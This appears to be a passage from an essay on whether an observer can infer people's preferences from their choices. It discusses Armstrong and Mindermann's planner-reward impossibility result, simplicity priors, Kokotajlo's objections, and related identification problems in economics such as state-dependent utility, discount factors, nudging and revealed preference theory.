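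Keinath-Esmail and Louis (2025), in *The Uses and Limitations of Occam Algorithms*, reach a similar conclusion about learning procedures that look for a fairly short hypothesis that fits the data. The philosopher Daniel Herrmann had argued that a procedure could do just as well by considering only the most complex hypotheses, because the mathematical guarantee depends on how many hypotheses the procedure considers, not on how simple they are. Keinath-Esmail and Louis reply that there may be no most complex hypothesis, since descriptions can get longer without end. Complexity does have a lower limit, so a learner who knows nothing about the answer can start with the shortest hypotheses and allow longer ones until the right one is included. They consider this a good practical reason to search in order of simplicity, but agree with Herrmann that it gives no reason to think the simpler of two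 hypotheses is truer.

The practical reason doesn't help the director, because it concerns learning to predict, and all compatible pairs make the same predictions. Rathmanner and Hutter, who defend Solomonoff's method as a solution to the problem of induction, also hold that only a model's predictions matter for practical purposes. To use simplicity to choose between reward functions, the director needs the stronger claim that short descriptions of people tend to be the true ones. That may be so, but it is a substantive assumption about people.

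### Counting running time as well

A short program can still take a very long time to run. If the degenerate pairs are short but slow, a measure that also counts running time could exclude them. The account in which Mira wants whatever she does seems to be slow in this way. To find the best of ten desserts, the greedy planner scores each one by running her whole policy to check whether she would take it, so it runs the policy ten times when once would be enough.

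In an appendix, Armstrong and Mindermann consider two such measures, which add either the running time or its logarithm to the program's length. Their Proposition 10 extends Proposition 7 to both. The account in which Mira wants nothing runs her policy once and never uses the reward function, so it is about as fast as the policy itself. For the greedy account, they let the planner read the reward function's source code. A modified planner checks whether the code has the form "1 if the policy does this, otherwise 0". If it does, the planner skips the search, runs the policy once and copies the result. Otherwise, it searches as usual. Its output is always the same as the original greedy planner's. The same method speeds up the anti-greedy account.

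Armstrong and Mindermann only sketch the proof, and the greedy and anti-greedy cases depend on letting planners read code. The case in which Mira wants nothing does not depend on this, and one fast degenerate pair is enough to create the problem. They add that penalising complexity in only the planner or only the reward function wouldn't help, because the account in which Mira wants nothing has the simplest possible reward function and the greedy account has a very simple planner.

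Machine learning engineers usually discourage complexity in other ways, known as regularisation, such as penalising a model for large internal numbers. In a note to Armstrong's *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever…*, an earlier presentation of the result, the editor warns that the proof is specific to Kolmogorov complexity and does not clearly extend to every kind of regularisation, but considers the proof suggestive evidence that the other kinds would fail too.

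### The step without a proof

Nothing so far rules out that the believable pair is the shortest. Armstrong and Mindermann think it isn't, but in the published paper this is only a conjecture, which they support with qualitative arguments. Conjecture 9 is that, for a human policy and a reasonable language, a believable pair is not close to the minimum complexity.

Their main argument concerns information. For any pair, we can calculate the person's shortfall in each situation, which is the score of what she does minus the best score immediately available. Mira's shortfalls are as follows.

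| Account of Mira | Shortfall when cake is first | Shortfall when fruit is first |
|---|---|---|
| Wants nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Wants whatever she does | 0 | 0 |
| Wants the opposite of whatever she does | −1 | −1 |
| Fruit lover | −1 | 0 |
| Cake lover | 0 | −1 |

On the degenerate accounts the shortfall never varies, so describing it takes almost no code. On the believable accounts it varies with the situation, and we can't work it out from "take the first dessert" unless we also know which dessert she likes. For a real person, a believable account has to specify how far she falls short in almost every situation she could meet. A shopper's willingness to pay more for chocolate after seeing a large number, for instance, has to count as a bias, while her willingness to pay more for better-tasting chocolate has to count as a preference.

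Another argument is that economists, psychologists and philosophers have long tried to separate preferences from errors without finding a simple method. According to Armstrong, the task still feels easy because people have a built-in ability to infer what others think and want. Like walking or recognising faces, this ability seems simple to us but is very hard to program.

In the first version of the paper, Armstrong and Mindermann presented the step as a theorem. But the theorem assumed that describing the policy and the shortfalls together takes substantially more code than describing the policy alone, which is most of what they needed to show, so it is more accurate to call the step a conjecture. The reviewer who worried about the constant called this a strong assumption that the paper did not justify, although the authors' reply later persuaded the reviewer that it was plausible.

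In *Preferences and biases, the information argument*, Armstrong argues that a person's biases and preferences together contain more information than her full policy, so nobody can deduce them from the policy alone. When a reader doubted this, he replied that "humans are always fully rational" explains all human behaviour and is strictly simpler than any explanation that includes biases. His reply goes beyond what he and Mindermann proved. The fully rational explanation still needs a reward function that fits everything the person does, and Proposition 7 shows only that this explanation is close to the shortest.

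### Kokotajlo's reply

The AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo objected that the believable pair might itself be the shortest way to generate the policy. Every degenerate pair contains the policy. If the shortest program for the policy applies a believable planner to a believable reward function, as in Omar's case, then each degenerate pair consists of the believable pair plus extra code, and a search for short programs will find the believable pair first. Kokotajlo still suspects that simplicity is insufficient, but he thinks Armstrong and Mindermann's arguments barely support that conclusion.

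He grants that a believable account of a person would be enormously complicated, but argues that any other way of generating that person's behaviour would be too, and that only the difference in complexity matters. He also denies that more information means more complexity. Every compatible pair, including the shortest, settles some questions that the policy leaves open, so this extra information doesn't show that a pair's program is longer.

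Armstrong replied that the amount of extra information matters. He compared the pairs to compressed files. Suppose two files unpack to the same picture, but one also unpacks to a second, complicated picture that has little to do with the first. The file containing both pictures must be larger. The first picture stands for the policy and the second for the shortfalls. Kokotajlo answered that this assumes what Armstrong needs to prove. If the believable pair is the shortest generator of the policy, the two pictures are closely related and including the second adds almost nothing to the file's size.

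Kokotajlo is right about the logic. Armstrong's remaining defence was that nobody has found a simple way to get from the policy to the shortfalls. But "simple" here means short to write down, and a short procedure can be impossible to carry out in practice. If Kokotajlo's hypothesis is true, one such procedure is to find the shortest program that generates the person's policy and read the shortfalls off it. No one could complete that search for a human being, so it is not surprising that no one has found the answer.

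A better reason to doubt the hypothesis is that separating wants from biases can take many extra bits. Suppose Omar also has Mira's weakness, so he takes the dessert with the highest total of sweetness plus a bonus for coming first. The shortest program for his behaviour will probably contain both terms, but it won't necessarily mark either as a want or a bias. He may want sweetness and get distracted by position, want the nearest dessert and get distracted by sugar, or want both. An observer needs about one extra bit per term to record which is which. If a person's behaviour depends on a thousand terms, that could mean a thousand extra bits, whereas the rule "count every term as a want" is short however many terms there are. A thousand bits may be a tiny part of the whole program, but under Solomonoff's weights they make the believable pair less likely by a factor of 2 to the power of 1,000.

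The believable pair could still be the simplest if the terms were already sorted, for instance because the shortest description of a brain keeps its goals separate from the machinery that pursues them. Nobody knows whether it does. In a 2020 talk, Armstrong described an agent whose design an observer knows completely, with one component for knowledge and another for preferences. If someone erases the labels, the observer may not be able to restore them, because both components have the same connections to the rest of the design. In the discussion, the researcher Daniel Filan suggested that a preference does more than affect a decision, as other things in the head can, because it makes someone more inclined to choose the preferred option. Armstrong agreed that the field needs a richer notion of preference, but he thought that adding this kind of structure would rule out a huge number of interpretations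 and still leave far too many.

### The comparison with physics

Kokotajlo also thinks that the argument proves too much. Physicists explain the history of the universe by combining laws with initial conditions, much as an observer explains a policy by combining a planner with a reward function. Physics has degenerate pairs too. In one, the initial conditions are empty and a single law lists every event that ever happens. In another, the initial conditions contain the whole history and the laws do nothing. An observer can build both pairs from the shortest description of the history, so they are almost as short as the shortest pair. If such pairs show that simplicity cannot identify preferences, they should also show that it cannot identify the laws of nature, and few philosophers of science would accept that conclusion on these grounds.

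Armstrong answers that physicists mostly want predictions. In *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* he imagines a rival to general relativity in which tiny invisible angels push every particle exactly where Einstein's equations would send it. No experiment could distinguish the two theories, but this hardly matters because engineers could use either. Two theories of what someone wants can also make identical predictions, but a helper will do very different things depending on which one it acts on. For example, one reader commented on the post that we usually assume people who avoid heroin don't want it, but the same behaviour fits someone who wants heroin and keeps making the mistake of not taking it.

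Kokotajlo responded that besides making predictions, physicists ask what would have happened if things had been different, such as whether anyone would have launched nuclear missiles if the launch codes had appeared on the internet. To answer, they change the conditions and apply the same laws. If the only law is a list of everything that actually happened, it gives the same outcome under any conditions, which implies that publishing the codes would have been perfectly safe. A degenerate split can therefore lead to wrong answers in physics too.

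This is a good reply, but another participant in the discussion pointed out a difference that favours Armstrong. The laws of nature apply repeatedly to different circumstances, so a single history contains countless examples of what they do. An observer who studies one person sees her planner applied to only one reward function. He could study a thousand people and make the further assumption that they all share a planner. That would rule out the account in which people want nothing, because a planner that ignores its input can't produce a thousand different policies. But the greedy and anti-greedy accounts would survive, and so would the negation of whatever pair he settled on.

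The negated pair raised a similar dispute. Kokotajlo argued that if simplicity can't separate a pair from its negation, it can't separate any theory from a version with two cancelling reversals, which would make it useless everywhere. Armstrong took the example as a sign that preferences are different. Physicists could call electrons positive and protons negative, adjust the equations to match, and predict everything they predict now. This would be harmless because they would always use the new labels and the adjusted equations together. But a helper maximises the reward function without the planner, so the planner's minus sign no longer cancels the one in the reward function.

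### Ruling out bad pairs one at a time

Armstrong doubts that a little extra information would be enough to make a preference for simplicity work. He agrees that two bits would exclude the three degenerate pairs, but he expects others that are almost as bad to take their place. Armstrong and Mindermann give an example in response to the suggestion that the planner and the reward function should be about equally complex. This requirement excludes the standard three, but an observer can still divide the situations into two groups and use a different degenerate pair in each. Mira might then want nothing when the cake comes first, and want to do whatever she does when the fruit comes first. Armstrong thinks that by the time an observer has excluded all such combinations, the observer will have specified the believable pair by hand.

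A reader of Armstrong's earlier post was more hopeful. He had picked up a knife that morning and made a sandwich instead of injuring himself. He argued that this one example rules out the reward functions that score injury at least as highly as a sandwich, and that further examples would rule out more. Armstrong replied that the reader would find such constraints much trickier once he tried to state them explicitly. Another commenter proposed requiring that a person's behaviour serve her reward function much better than random behaviour would. The reply was that if people are unknowingly making the future worse than random actions would, an AI system applying this rule would conclude that they want the bad outcome.

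The amount of work left to do by hand depends on how many bits longer the believable pair is than the shortest one, which neither Conjecture 9 nor the propositions specify. If the gap is g bits, only about 2^g compatible pairs can be as short as the believable one. A yes-or-no judgement that splits these candidates evenly removes half of them, so about g such judgements would be enough. A small team could make the judgements for a gap of a thousand bits in a week, but a gap of a billion bits would be hopeless without some general rule. This estimate assumes that the judgements are correct and that someone can find questions that split the candidates evenly, which is difficult when nobody can list the candidates.

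Armstrong hopes that the number of starting assumptions needed is manageable. In his 2020 talk he suggested that a modest set might let a program use the whole psychology literature, in which psychologists have already classified many behaviours as biases.

### Whether there is a reward function to find

Both sides have mostly assumed that some planner-reward pair is the right one. One participant in the exchange with Kokotajlo said he would be astonished if people had a reward function in their heads that drove their behaviour. If they don't, the shortest description of a person would not involve planners and rewards, and the shortest planner-reward pair would be a clumsy translation of it. Kokotajlo had ended his own argument with a similar conclusion. He expects a mature science of the mind to describe behaviour with many components that don't divide neatly into two groups. People would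 then have to debate which components a helper should respect and which it should correct, and he doubts that simplicity could settle the debate.

Simplicity may still help with the earlier question of whether to describe a system in terms of goals at all. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, compare two kinds of description. A device description gives the system's response to each input, while an agent description gives the function the system optimises. They use Bayes' rule to calculate the probability of each kind of description from the system's behaviour alone, and demonstrate the method on an object moving around a small grid.

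Omar, who picks the sweetest dessert from any menu, would probably count as an agent on a test like this, because a goal summarises his choices compactly. Mira in the dessert line might well count as a device, because the rule "take the first dessert" explains her choices without a goal. Her degenerate account, in which she wants nothing, is a device description with an empty reward function. It may be a fair summary of what she does at lunch, but the director can't conclude from it that she doesn't care what she eats.

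## Similar limits found in economics

Economists found versions of this problem before Armstrong and Mindermann wrote their proof. They usually assumed much more about people, often that everyone chooses perfectly, and still found facts about what people want that choices could not reveal. Assuming that Mira is fully rational would therefore solve only part of the problem.

### A woman who minimises her own happiness

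Rubinstein and Salant imagine someone whose desires are so clear that an observer could measure how happy each option would make her. Yet she always behaves as if she wanted as little happiness as possible. The cause may be a fault in her mental processes or a rule of thumb unrelated to her desires.

Suppose a diner would get 3 units of happiness from fish, 2 from pasta and 1 from salad, but always chooses the dish that would make her least happy. She takes salad from the full menu, and pasta when the salad runs out. These choices satisfy the weak axiom, because the worst dish on a menu is still the worst after other dishes are removed. An economist can therefore explain all her choices with the ranking salad, pasta, fish, which is the reverse of her mental preference. No consistency test would show that the ranking is reversed, because her choices never contradict each other.

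Armstrong and Mindermann's negated planner-reward pair describes the same situation, but they start with the woman's choices and show that she is indistinguishable from someone who loves salad and chooses well. Rubinstein and Salant can say that the economist is wrong because they start with what she wants. For this they rely on the happiness measure, which a real economist doesn't have.

What the economist can infer from her choices depends on what else he assumes. If he is sure that she either always maximises or always minimises, he knows her ranking except for its direction, which he could determine by learning which of two dishes she enjoys more. If she may be following a rule of thumb unrelated to her preferences, he can't trust the ranking in either direction. Rubinstein and Salant call the example extreme, and it is hard to imagine anyone living this way for long, but it shows that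 a person's choices can be perfectly consistent and still go completely against her preferences.

### When having a choice changes the outcome

Suppose that people make no mistakes. Köszegi and Rabin (2008), in *Revealed Mistakes and Revealed Preferences*, ask what a planner should choose for someone to make her as well off as possible. The classical answer is whatever she would choose for herself. This assumes that she ranks the options the same way whether she picks one or has one imposed on her.

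They drop this assumption and let utility depend on the menu as well as on the outcome. Write u(cake | {cake, death}) for a person's utility when she gets cake and could have had a painful death instead. Her preferences might satisfy both of these inequalities:

u(cake | {cake, death}) > u(death | {cake, death})

u(death | {death}) > u(cake | {cake}).

She then chooses the cake whenever she has a choice, but she is better off having a painful death imposed on her than having cake imposed on her. The inequalities involve four separate quantities, so her choice from the larger menu doesn't restrict how she ranks the two impositions. A planner who wanted the best for her would have to kill her, and none of her choices would show this or rule it out.

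Asking her to choose between a menu that contains only cake and a menu that contains only death doesn't help him, because both outcomes are still available while she decides. She is therefore choosing from {cake, death} and will again end up with cake. Köszegi and Rabin let utility depend on every final outcome she can reach, however many steps the decision has, so more elaborate questions fail for the same reason. They call this the impossibility of "Skinnerian" welfare economics, after the psychologist B. F. Skinner, who studied behaviour without appealing to inner states.

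Less dramatic cases are easy to find. A guest takes the smaller of two slices of cake because she doesn't want to look greedy, although she would be happier if her host put the larger one in front of her. If he asks whether she would like that, saying yes would amount to requesting the larger slice, so she says no. A host who relies on her choices will always give her the smaller slice.

In Armstrong and Mindermann's terms, the observer knows that the planner is flawless but still can't work out the whole reward function. Adding the same amount to every score on a menu never changes what a person picks from it, so the observer can learn how she ranks the options within each menu, but not how an outcome on one menu compares with an outcome on another. He learns nothing from a menu with only one option.

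Amin and Singh's procedure for recovering a flawless agent's rewards avoids this difficulty only because their agent gets a fixed reward in each state, whatever other states it could have reached. If the agent also cared about its alternatives, the procedure would show how it values the things it chooses but not how it values the same things when someone imposes them.

Köszegi and Rabin want economists to admit that standard theory already depends on assumptions that no action could test. A theory of mistakes is then no worse for needing some too, and they propose one that uses bets. They don't suspect anyone of secretly preferring an imposed death, and they think standard theory's assumptions are often very reasonable, though they add that psychology gives many reasons to doubt the one at issue here.

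### Bets mix beliefs with values

When people are uncertain what will happen, an observer has to infer what they believe as well as what they want. Economists usually infer beliefs from bets. Someone who prefers a bet that pays £10 if it rains to one that pays £10 if it stays dry presumably thinks rain is more likely.

In *Do bets reveal beliefs?*, Baccelli (2015) describes an expert on a foreign election who believes that a certain candidate will win. She thinks his victory would be so disastrous that she wouldn't care about any money she received after it, so she bets on his defeat. Anyone who inferred her beliefs from her bets would wrongly conclude that she expects him to lose.

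Theorists call this state-dependent utility, because the value of an outcome depends on the state of the world in which it occurs. A milder version of the expert would still care somewhat about money if the candidate won. A bet pays her x pounds if he wins and y pounds if he loses. She is perfectly rational and always takes the bet with the highest expected utility. Her choices depend only on the total, x + y, and at least three explanations fit them.

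| Account of the expert | Probability that he wins | Value of £1 if he wins | Value of £1 if he loses | Expected utility of the bet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thinks the race is even and values money equally either way | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.5x + 0.5y |
| Expects him to win and would then care less about money | 0.8 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.2x + 0.2y |
| Expects him to lose but would care more about money if he won | 0.1 | 9 | 1 | 0.9x + 0.9y |

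Each account ranks every possible bet by x + y. Her choices depend only on the probability of each state multiplied by the value of money in that state. An observer can therefore assign her any nonzero probabilities and rescale the values to keep the products in the same proportion.

The American statistician Leonard Savage proved in 1954 that if someone's choices satisfy certain axioms, a unique set of probabilities and an essentially unique utility function explain them. His theorem considers only utility functions that give an outcome the same value in every state, so it is consistent with the table. Baccelli (2021) emphasises in *Expected Utility in 3D* that there are infinitely many more explanations without that restriction. He adds that an observer can find still more by letting an outcome's value depend on the act that led to it.

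An observer can detect some kinds of state-dependence from choices. The economist Robert Aumann raised a well-known case in a letter to Savage, about a Mr Smith whose wife is about to have an operation that will either cure or kill her. In one of Baccelli's versions, Smith thinks the chances are even. A sum of x pounds is worth x to him if she lives, but only √x if she dies, because he would become more cautious without her. For a prize of £100 he would rather bet on her survival, since 0.5 × 100 is more than 0.5 × 10. For a prize of 25p he would rather bet on her death, since 0.5 × 0.25 is less than 0.5 × 0.5. His bets imply that her survival is both more and less likely than her death, which violates one of Savage's axioms, so an observer can tell that something is wrong. The election expert's bets show no such inconsistency, because the value she places on money changes by the same proportion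 at every stake.

An observer can infer a supposedly unique probability by assuming that outcomes have the same value in every state, but *State-Dependent Utilities* shows that this probability depends on what he counts as the same outcome. Suppose that a euro will be worth £1 if the candidate wins and 50p if he loses, and that the expert is indifferent between getting £1 if he wins and £1 if he loses. An economist who assumes that a pound has the same value to her whether he wins or loses infers that she thinks the race is even. In euros, she is indifferent between €1 if he wins and €2 if he loses, so a colleague who assumes that a euro has the same value to her either way infers that she thinks the candidate is twice as likely to win as to lose.

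This doesn't make the expert's bets harder to predict, and some theorists consider it harmless. But it matters to anyone who wants to know her opinion or to help people. For example, information may change the minds of people who smoke because they underestimate the risk, but nicotine patches will do more good for those who know the risk and find quitting miserable.

Schmeidler, Karni and Vind (1983), in *On State Dependent Preferences and Subjective Probabilities*, propose to separate beliefs from values by also considering what a person would prefer under hypothetical odds. Suppose the expert in the middle row of the table imagines that the race is even. She would then want £4 payable on the candidate's victory in place of every £1 payable on his defeat, which shows that his victory would make money worth a quarter as much to her. Combining this with her real bets gives her real odds. *On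 the Determination of Subjective Probability by Choices* objects that their system depends on an arbitrary choice of hypothetical odds and so doesn't guarantee a unique answer. It develops other axioms that do guarantee one.

Preferences of this kind go beyond choices, since nobody can make the expert bet on odds she doesn't believe. Baccelli argues that any complete solution has to go beyond choices in some such way. In *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility*, Baccelli (2019) says most of the literature holds that the problem can be solved only when the person can influence which state comes about, but he thinks it can be solved without this influence.

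In Armstrong and Mindermann's setup, the observer already has the expert's answers to hypothetical questions. The answers help him only if he assumes that she answers honestly and would act as she says, which is an assumption about her planner.

### Patience and enjoyment

People also do things for later benefits, and an observer has to know how patient they are to infer what they want from those choices. Economists study decisions like these, such as when to retire, with dynamic discrete choice models. In each period, a person picks from a short list of options. She weighs the future against the present by a discount factor, and her choice also depends on passing influences, called shocks, that the observer can't see.

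*Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) gives an example of what these models are for. Denmark has long taxed new cars heavily and has rarely changed the tax by much, so past data can't show what a large cut would do. Economists instead estimated what Danish drivers want and calculated that a lower tax on new cars and a higher tax on petrol would make most Danes better off, while also raising revenue and reducing emissions. To claim that people would be better off, economists need to estimate their utility as well as forecast what they would buy.

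The economist John Rust proved in 1994 that choices do not determine the utility function in dynamic choice models, even if the observer knows the discount factor and the distribution of the shocks. *Inverse Problems and Nonparametric Identification of Dynamic Structural Models* (Rust, 2003) gives a short proof. Choices show only how much better one option is than another in the same situation, so the observer can assign any value to each situation and adjust the utilities to match. Cao and colleagues later found the same freedom in inverse reinforcement learning.

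Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, explains why the results match. He proves that the economists' usual model and a standard model in inverse reinforcement learning predict the same behaviour. The models differ in how they explain the randomness in people's choices. The economists' model attributes it to shocks to what a person wants, while the other model includes a bonus for varying what she does. If a diner takes fruit on three days out of four, the economists' model implies that she wanted something else on the fourth day. In the other model, her tastes never changed. Because both models predict the same behaviour, no record of her situations and actions can show which is right.

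The discount factor is also unknown. Suppose a man goes to the gym on half of his free evenings, and each visit improves his health next month by an amount that will be worth 10 to him then. In the usual version of the model, going half the time means that going and staying at home have the same total value to him. If his discount factor is 0.9, the health benefit is worth 9 to him tonight, so the visit itself must be worth −9 to him. If his discount factor is 0, he cares nothing about next month, so he must be neutral about the visit itself.

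| Discount factor | How much he enjoys a visit | Attendance now | Attendance if the health benefit rises to 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | −9 | 50% | 71% |
| 0.5 | −5 | 50% | 62% |
| 0 | 0 | 50% | 50% |

*Identifying Dynamic Discrete Decision Processes* (Magnac and Thesmar, 2002) shows exactly how much observed choices leave undetermined in general. It assumes that people choose optimally and predict the future correctly. An observer can then pick any discount factor, any distribution of shocks, and any present and future values for one reference option, such as staying at home. For every such combination, exactly one set of utilities for the other options fits the observed choices, so the choices cannot rule out any combination.

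They also cite the economist Charles Manski's earlier result that every such model is equivalent to one in which the person ignores the future. Armstrong and Mindermann's account in which Mira wants whatever she does is similar, because it treats everything she does for later benefits as something she enjoys for itself.

But the three accounts of the man at the gym make different predictions once his future changes, as the last column of the table shows. The observer can therefore estimate the man's discount factor by finding something that changes the later benefit without changing what the visit is like tonight. Economists call the assumption that present utility stays the same an exclusion restriction. *Identifying the discount factor in dynamic discrete choice models* (Abbring and Daljord, 2020) mentions a study of textbooks. A textbook's expected resale price matters to students later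 but presumably doesn't affect how useful the book is this term.

Abbring and Daljord prove that, leaving aside values close to 1, one such restriction in general only narrows the discount factor to a finite set of values, though many researchers had thought it would determine the factor. When a change affects many later periods, the discount factor appears in the equation to the first power for the next period, squared for the one after, and so on, so several values may solve it.

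The 2025 paper explains that *Semiparametric Identification of the Discount Factor and Payoff Function* identifies the discount factor from assumptions about the shape of people's utility functions. Rust points out that firms are easier to study than consumers, because an observer may be able to see their profits. He also states that an economist who could run any experiment, including ones that change what people believe, could recover the whole model. In practice, researchers usually set the discount factor to a plausible value such as 0.95. Abbring and Daljord object that this often has no economic justification, because estimates of people's patience vary widely between settings.

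### When framed choices reveal a preference

The cafeteria director worries instead that Mira makes mistakes. Benkert and Netzer (2018) study this problem in *Informational Requirements of Nudging*. A nudge is a change of frame intended to improve other people's choices. Benkert and Netzer ask when an observer can learn which frame is best for a person by watching her choose under different frames.

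In Benkert and Netzer's model, a person has a strict ranking of the options that represents her well-being. A distortion function combines this ranking with the frame to give a behavioural preference, and she chooses as if she were maximising that preference. The distortion function plays the same role as a planner. Benkert and Netzer assume that the observer knows this function and that every ranking has at least one frame that doesn't distort it. A frame is optimal if, for every menu and every ranking that still fits the evidence, it leads to choices at least as good as those under any other frame.

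They call a ranking identifiable if every other ranking would lead to different behaviour under at least one frame. They prove that the observer can find an optimal frame, given enough data, if and only if the person's ranking is identifiable. If it is, he can watch her under every frame, work out her ranking and use a frame that doesn't distort it. If it isn't, some other ranking leads to the same behaviour under every frame, so he can't tell which of the two she has. An optimal frame would have to leave both rankings undistorted, but then the two would lead to different behaviour under that frame, which contradicts the assumption that they lead to the same behaviour under every frame.

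Choices reveal too little about a satisficer, who takes the first option that is good enough and, if none is, goes back for the best one. If cake and fruit are both good enough for Mira, she takes whichever comes first, so the director will never learn which she likes better. Benkert and Netzer prove that with a satisficer of this kind, no amount of data lets an observer conclude that any order is worse than another. The same is true of defaults when a person choosing between two options always accepts the default.

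In limited search, a person chooses without always looking at every option. Suppose Lena orders dessert from a website that shows two desserts on its first page and two on its second. She picks her favourite available dessert from the first page and looks at the second only if everything on the first has sold out. Her true ranking, from best to worst, is custard, apple pie, brownie, doughnut.

The site first puts apple pie and brownie on page one. By watching what she orders as different desserts sell out, the observer learns that she prefers apple pie to brownie and custard to doughnut, which leaves six possible rankings. The site then puts apple pie and doughnut on page one, and he learns that she prefers apple pie to doughnut and custard to brownie. Apple pie and custard are the top two in all four remaining rankings, so he can be sure that he should put them on page one, even though he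 doesn't know which of them she prefers.

Mira and Lena can look very similar because both tend to take what they see first. If the site offered only two desserts, one on each page, Lena would always take the one on page one, and we could learn as little about her tastes from her choices as we can from Mira's. With more desserts, Lena compares the ones on the same page, and those comparisons are reliable.

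Even when a person's ranking can be identified, finding it may take a very long time. With m options, the observer may need to watch the person under as many as m! − 1 frames, which is 3,628,799 for ten options. Benkert and Netzer construct a model that requires this many, while limited search requires only two or three.

They also consider an observer who isn't sure which distortion function is right. Their example has two options and two frames. Under one hypothesis, people choose according to their preferences when the cake comes first and against them when the fruit comes first. Under the other, the reverse is true. An observer who knew which hypothesis was true could infer Mira's ranking from her choices. Without knowing, the observer can't tell whether she is a cake lover confused by the fruit-first order or a fruit lover confused by the cake-first order, because her behaviour fits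 both equally well. This is another negated pair, since each hypothesis is the other with the preferences flipped. Benkert and Netzer suggest using evidence other than choices, such as eye-tracking or browsing records, to determine how people choose.

### How the limits differ in strength

In most of these results, a choice depends on two unknowns, and an observer can change an assumption about one and still explain the choice by adjusting the other. This is true of beliefs and values, and of patience and enjoyment. Menu-dependence leaves a gap for a simpler reason, which is that people reveal nothing when they have no choice to make.

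The utility minimiser is a single example, so it shows only that consistent choices are not enough to reveal what a person wants. The theorem about discount factors concerns data from an unchanged environment, so it may not apply when an economist can alter people's futures. Benkert and Netzer's condition may or may not be met, depending on how the person makes decisions.

State-dependence and menu-dependence are harder to overcome, because they remain however many choices the observer sees, even if the person never makes mistakes. Unlike Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, they don't require an unknown planner. But the observer can still infer far more than he could under the theorem. If he knows that the guest never makes mistakes, he can at least conclude that she would rather take the small slice than ask for the large one, which he couldn't do without any assumption about her planner.

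Some of the assumptions that would fill the gaps are also easier to accept than others. Almost anyone would readily assume that an imposed death is worse than an imposed cake, or that a pound is worth the same whether a coin lands heads or tails. It takes more confidence to say that a man dislikes the gym but is patient, and still more to say that Mira reached for the cake by mistake.

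## The view that preferences are patterns in choice

An economist can respond to all these gaps by adopting the strong form of revealed preference theory, according to which there is nothing behind the choices to find. Beck calls this view behaviourism, after the older movement in psychology, but it applies only to the word "preference" as economists use it. An economist who holds it can still tell a waiter that she prefers red wine and mean that she likes it better.

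### Mindless economics

The best-known defence is *The Case for Mindless Economics* (2011), an essay Gul and Pesendorfer wrote in about 2005 in response to neuroeconomics, which brings psychology and brain science into economics. Its supporters wanted to test economic models against physiological and psychological evidence, and to judge people's welfare by what makes them happy instead of what they choose. Gul and Pesendorfer reject both proposals.

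*"The Case For Mindless Economics", 10 years on*, a 2015 blog post, gives Gul and Pesendorfer's argument about evidence and quotes them at length. If a brain scan inspires a new theory of how people choose, and the theory predicts different choices from the old one, economists can test it by observing choices. If it predicts the same choices, Gul and Pesendorfer call the change "vacuous". They think, for example, that no physical examination could find a person's risk aversion, a number that describes how much someone would give up to avoid a gamble, because it "can only be revealed through choice behavior". They call using happiness to assess welfare "a form of social activism" because, in their view, it amounts to telling people to change their preferences or asking someone in authority to intervene for them.

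According to Econlib (2006), the essay is at its best when it relies on the sensible general point that results in one field can't contradict results in another if the two fields are about different things. A study of cats can't refute a theorem about prime numbers. Similarly, if "preference" in economics only means a pattern of choices, a brain scan can't show that an economist is wrong about someone's preferences.

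The argument about evidence is weaker than it looks, because a theory's predictions depend on what else the economist can observe. *"The Case For Mindless Economics", 10 years on* gives an example from finance. Stock market returns are slightly predictable over long periods. Some economists attribute this to changes in investors' willingness to take risks, and others to irrational expectations. Prices reflect both influences, so no record of prices can separate them, just as the election expert's bets could not separate her beliefs from her values. But if surveys of investors' expectations turned out to predict later prices, someone who read them could profit from price movements that an economist who ignored them would dismiss as random. Its author does agree with Gul and Pesendorfer about the practical difficulties, and could think of no important contribution that neuroscience had made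 to economics by 2015, although psychology had made some modest ones.

Dietrich and List (2016), in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, see no reason to decide in advance what counts as evidence. Other sciences accept new kinds of evidence as their instruments improve, as happened with the microscope. Theories are also usually about more than the evidence for them, as when archaeologists dig up pots and pans to learn how people lived. Schipper (2009), in *How mindless is standard economics really?*, argues that economists already use evidence other than choices, because their standard theory has content that no general choice procedure can reveal. The guest who would be happier if her host imposed the larger slice of cake on her seems to be an example.

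These objections count against Gul and Pesendorfer's rule about evidence, but they don't settle what a preference is. An economist could treat surveys and brain scans as evidence of what people will choose and still use the word "preference" only for the choices.

### What economists can leave out

The philosopher Johanna Thoma defends the behavioural definition on other grounds in *In defence of revealed preference theory* (2020) and *Folk Psychology and the Interpretation of Decision Theory* (2021). She argues that economists gain by treating the mind as a black box, though she doesn't deny that people have minds or that psychologists can study them. People choose out of habit, impulse, duty or careful calculation, and psychologists still disagree about much of how this works. A model of choice patterns applies in every case, as long as the choices are consistent. Researchers have applied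 it successfully to rats and pigeons, whose psychology presumably differs from ours.

Defining preferences as patterns in choice also means that economists don't have to guess at anything beyond their data, which are mostly records of choices.

Beck replies that functionalism offers most of the same advantages. Functionalists hold that something is a mental state because of what it does, not what it is made of. On this view, a preference is whatever combines with an agent's beliefs to produce its choices, and economists don't need to know how it works inside. Dietrich and List hold a view of this kind. Beck adds that a shorter inference is worth little if the resulting preferences can't explain or predict what economists want them to. He seems right on both points, so the case for behaviourism has to include an objection to functionalism.

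In Thoma's example, she drinks coffee one morning and tea the next, when she has an important meeting and wants to stay calm. Both drinks are in the kitchen on both days. If her flatmate describes the options as "coffee" and "tea", her choices conflict. He can't explain this by saying that she is indifferent, because he knows she would have chosen the same drink each day even if he had misplaced it and she had to look for it. To find a consistent ranking, he has to describe the options in more detail, as "coffee on a day with a meeting", "tea on a day without one" and so on. He soon also has to mention how good the coffee is, whether the milk is running out and whether she is trying to impress a tea drinker.

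Thoma argues that people seldom have attitudes to anything so specific. On the quiet morning, the woman in the example drank coffee because she likes the taste, and she didn't think about meetings. Simple attitudes, such as enjoying coffee and wanting steady nerves, explain what she did, but the ranking in her flatmate's model contains neither. If he says the model describes her mental states, he credits her with many attitudes she has never formed. He avoids this if he says it describes her choices, and he can still infer from the pattern that she likes coffee.

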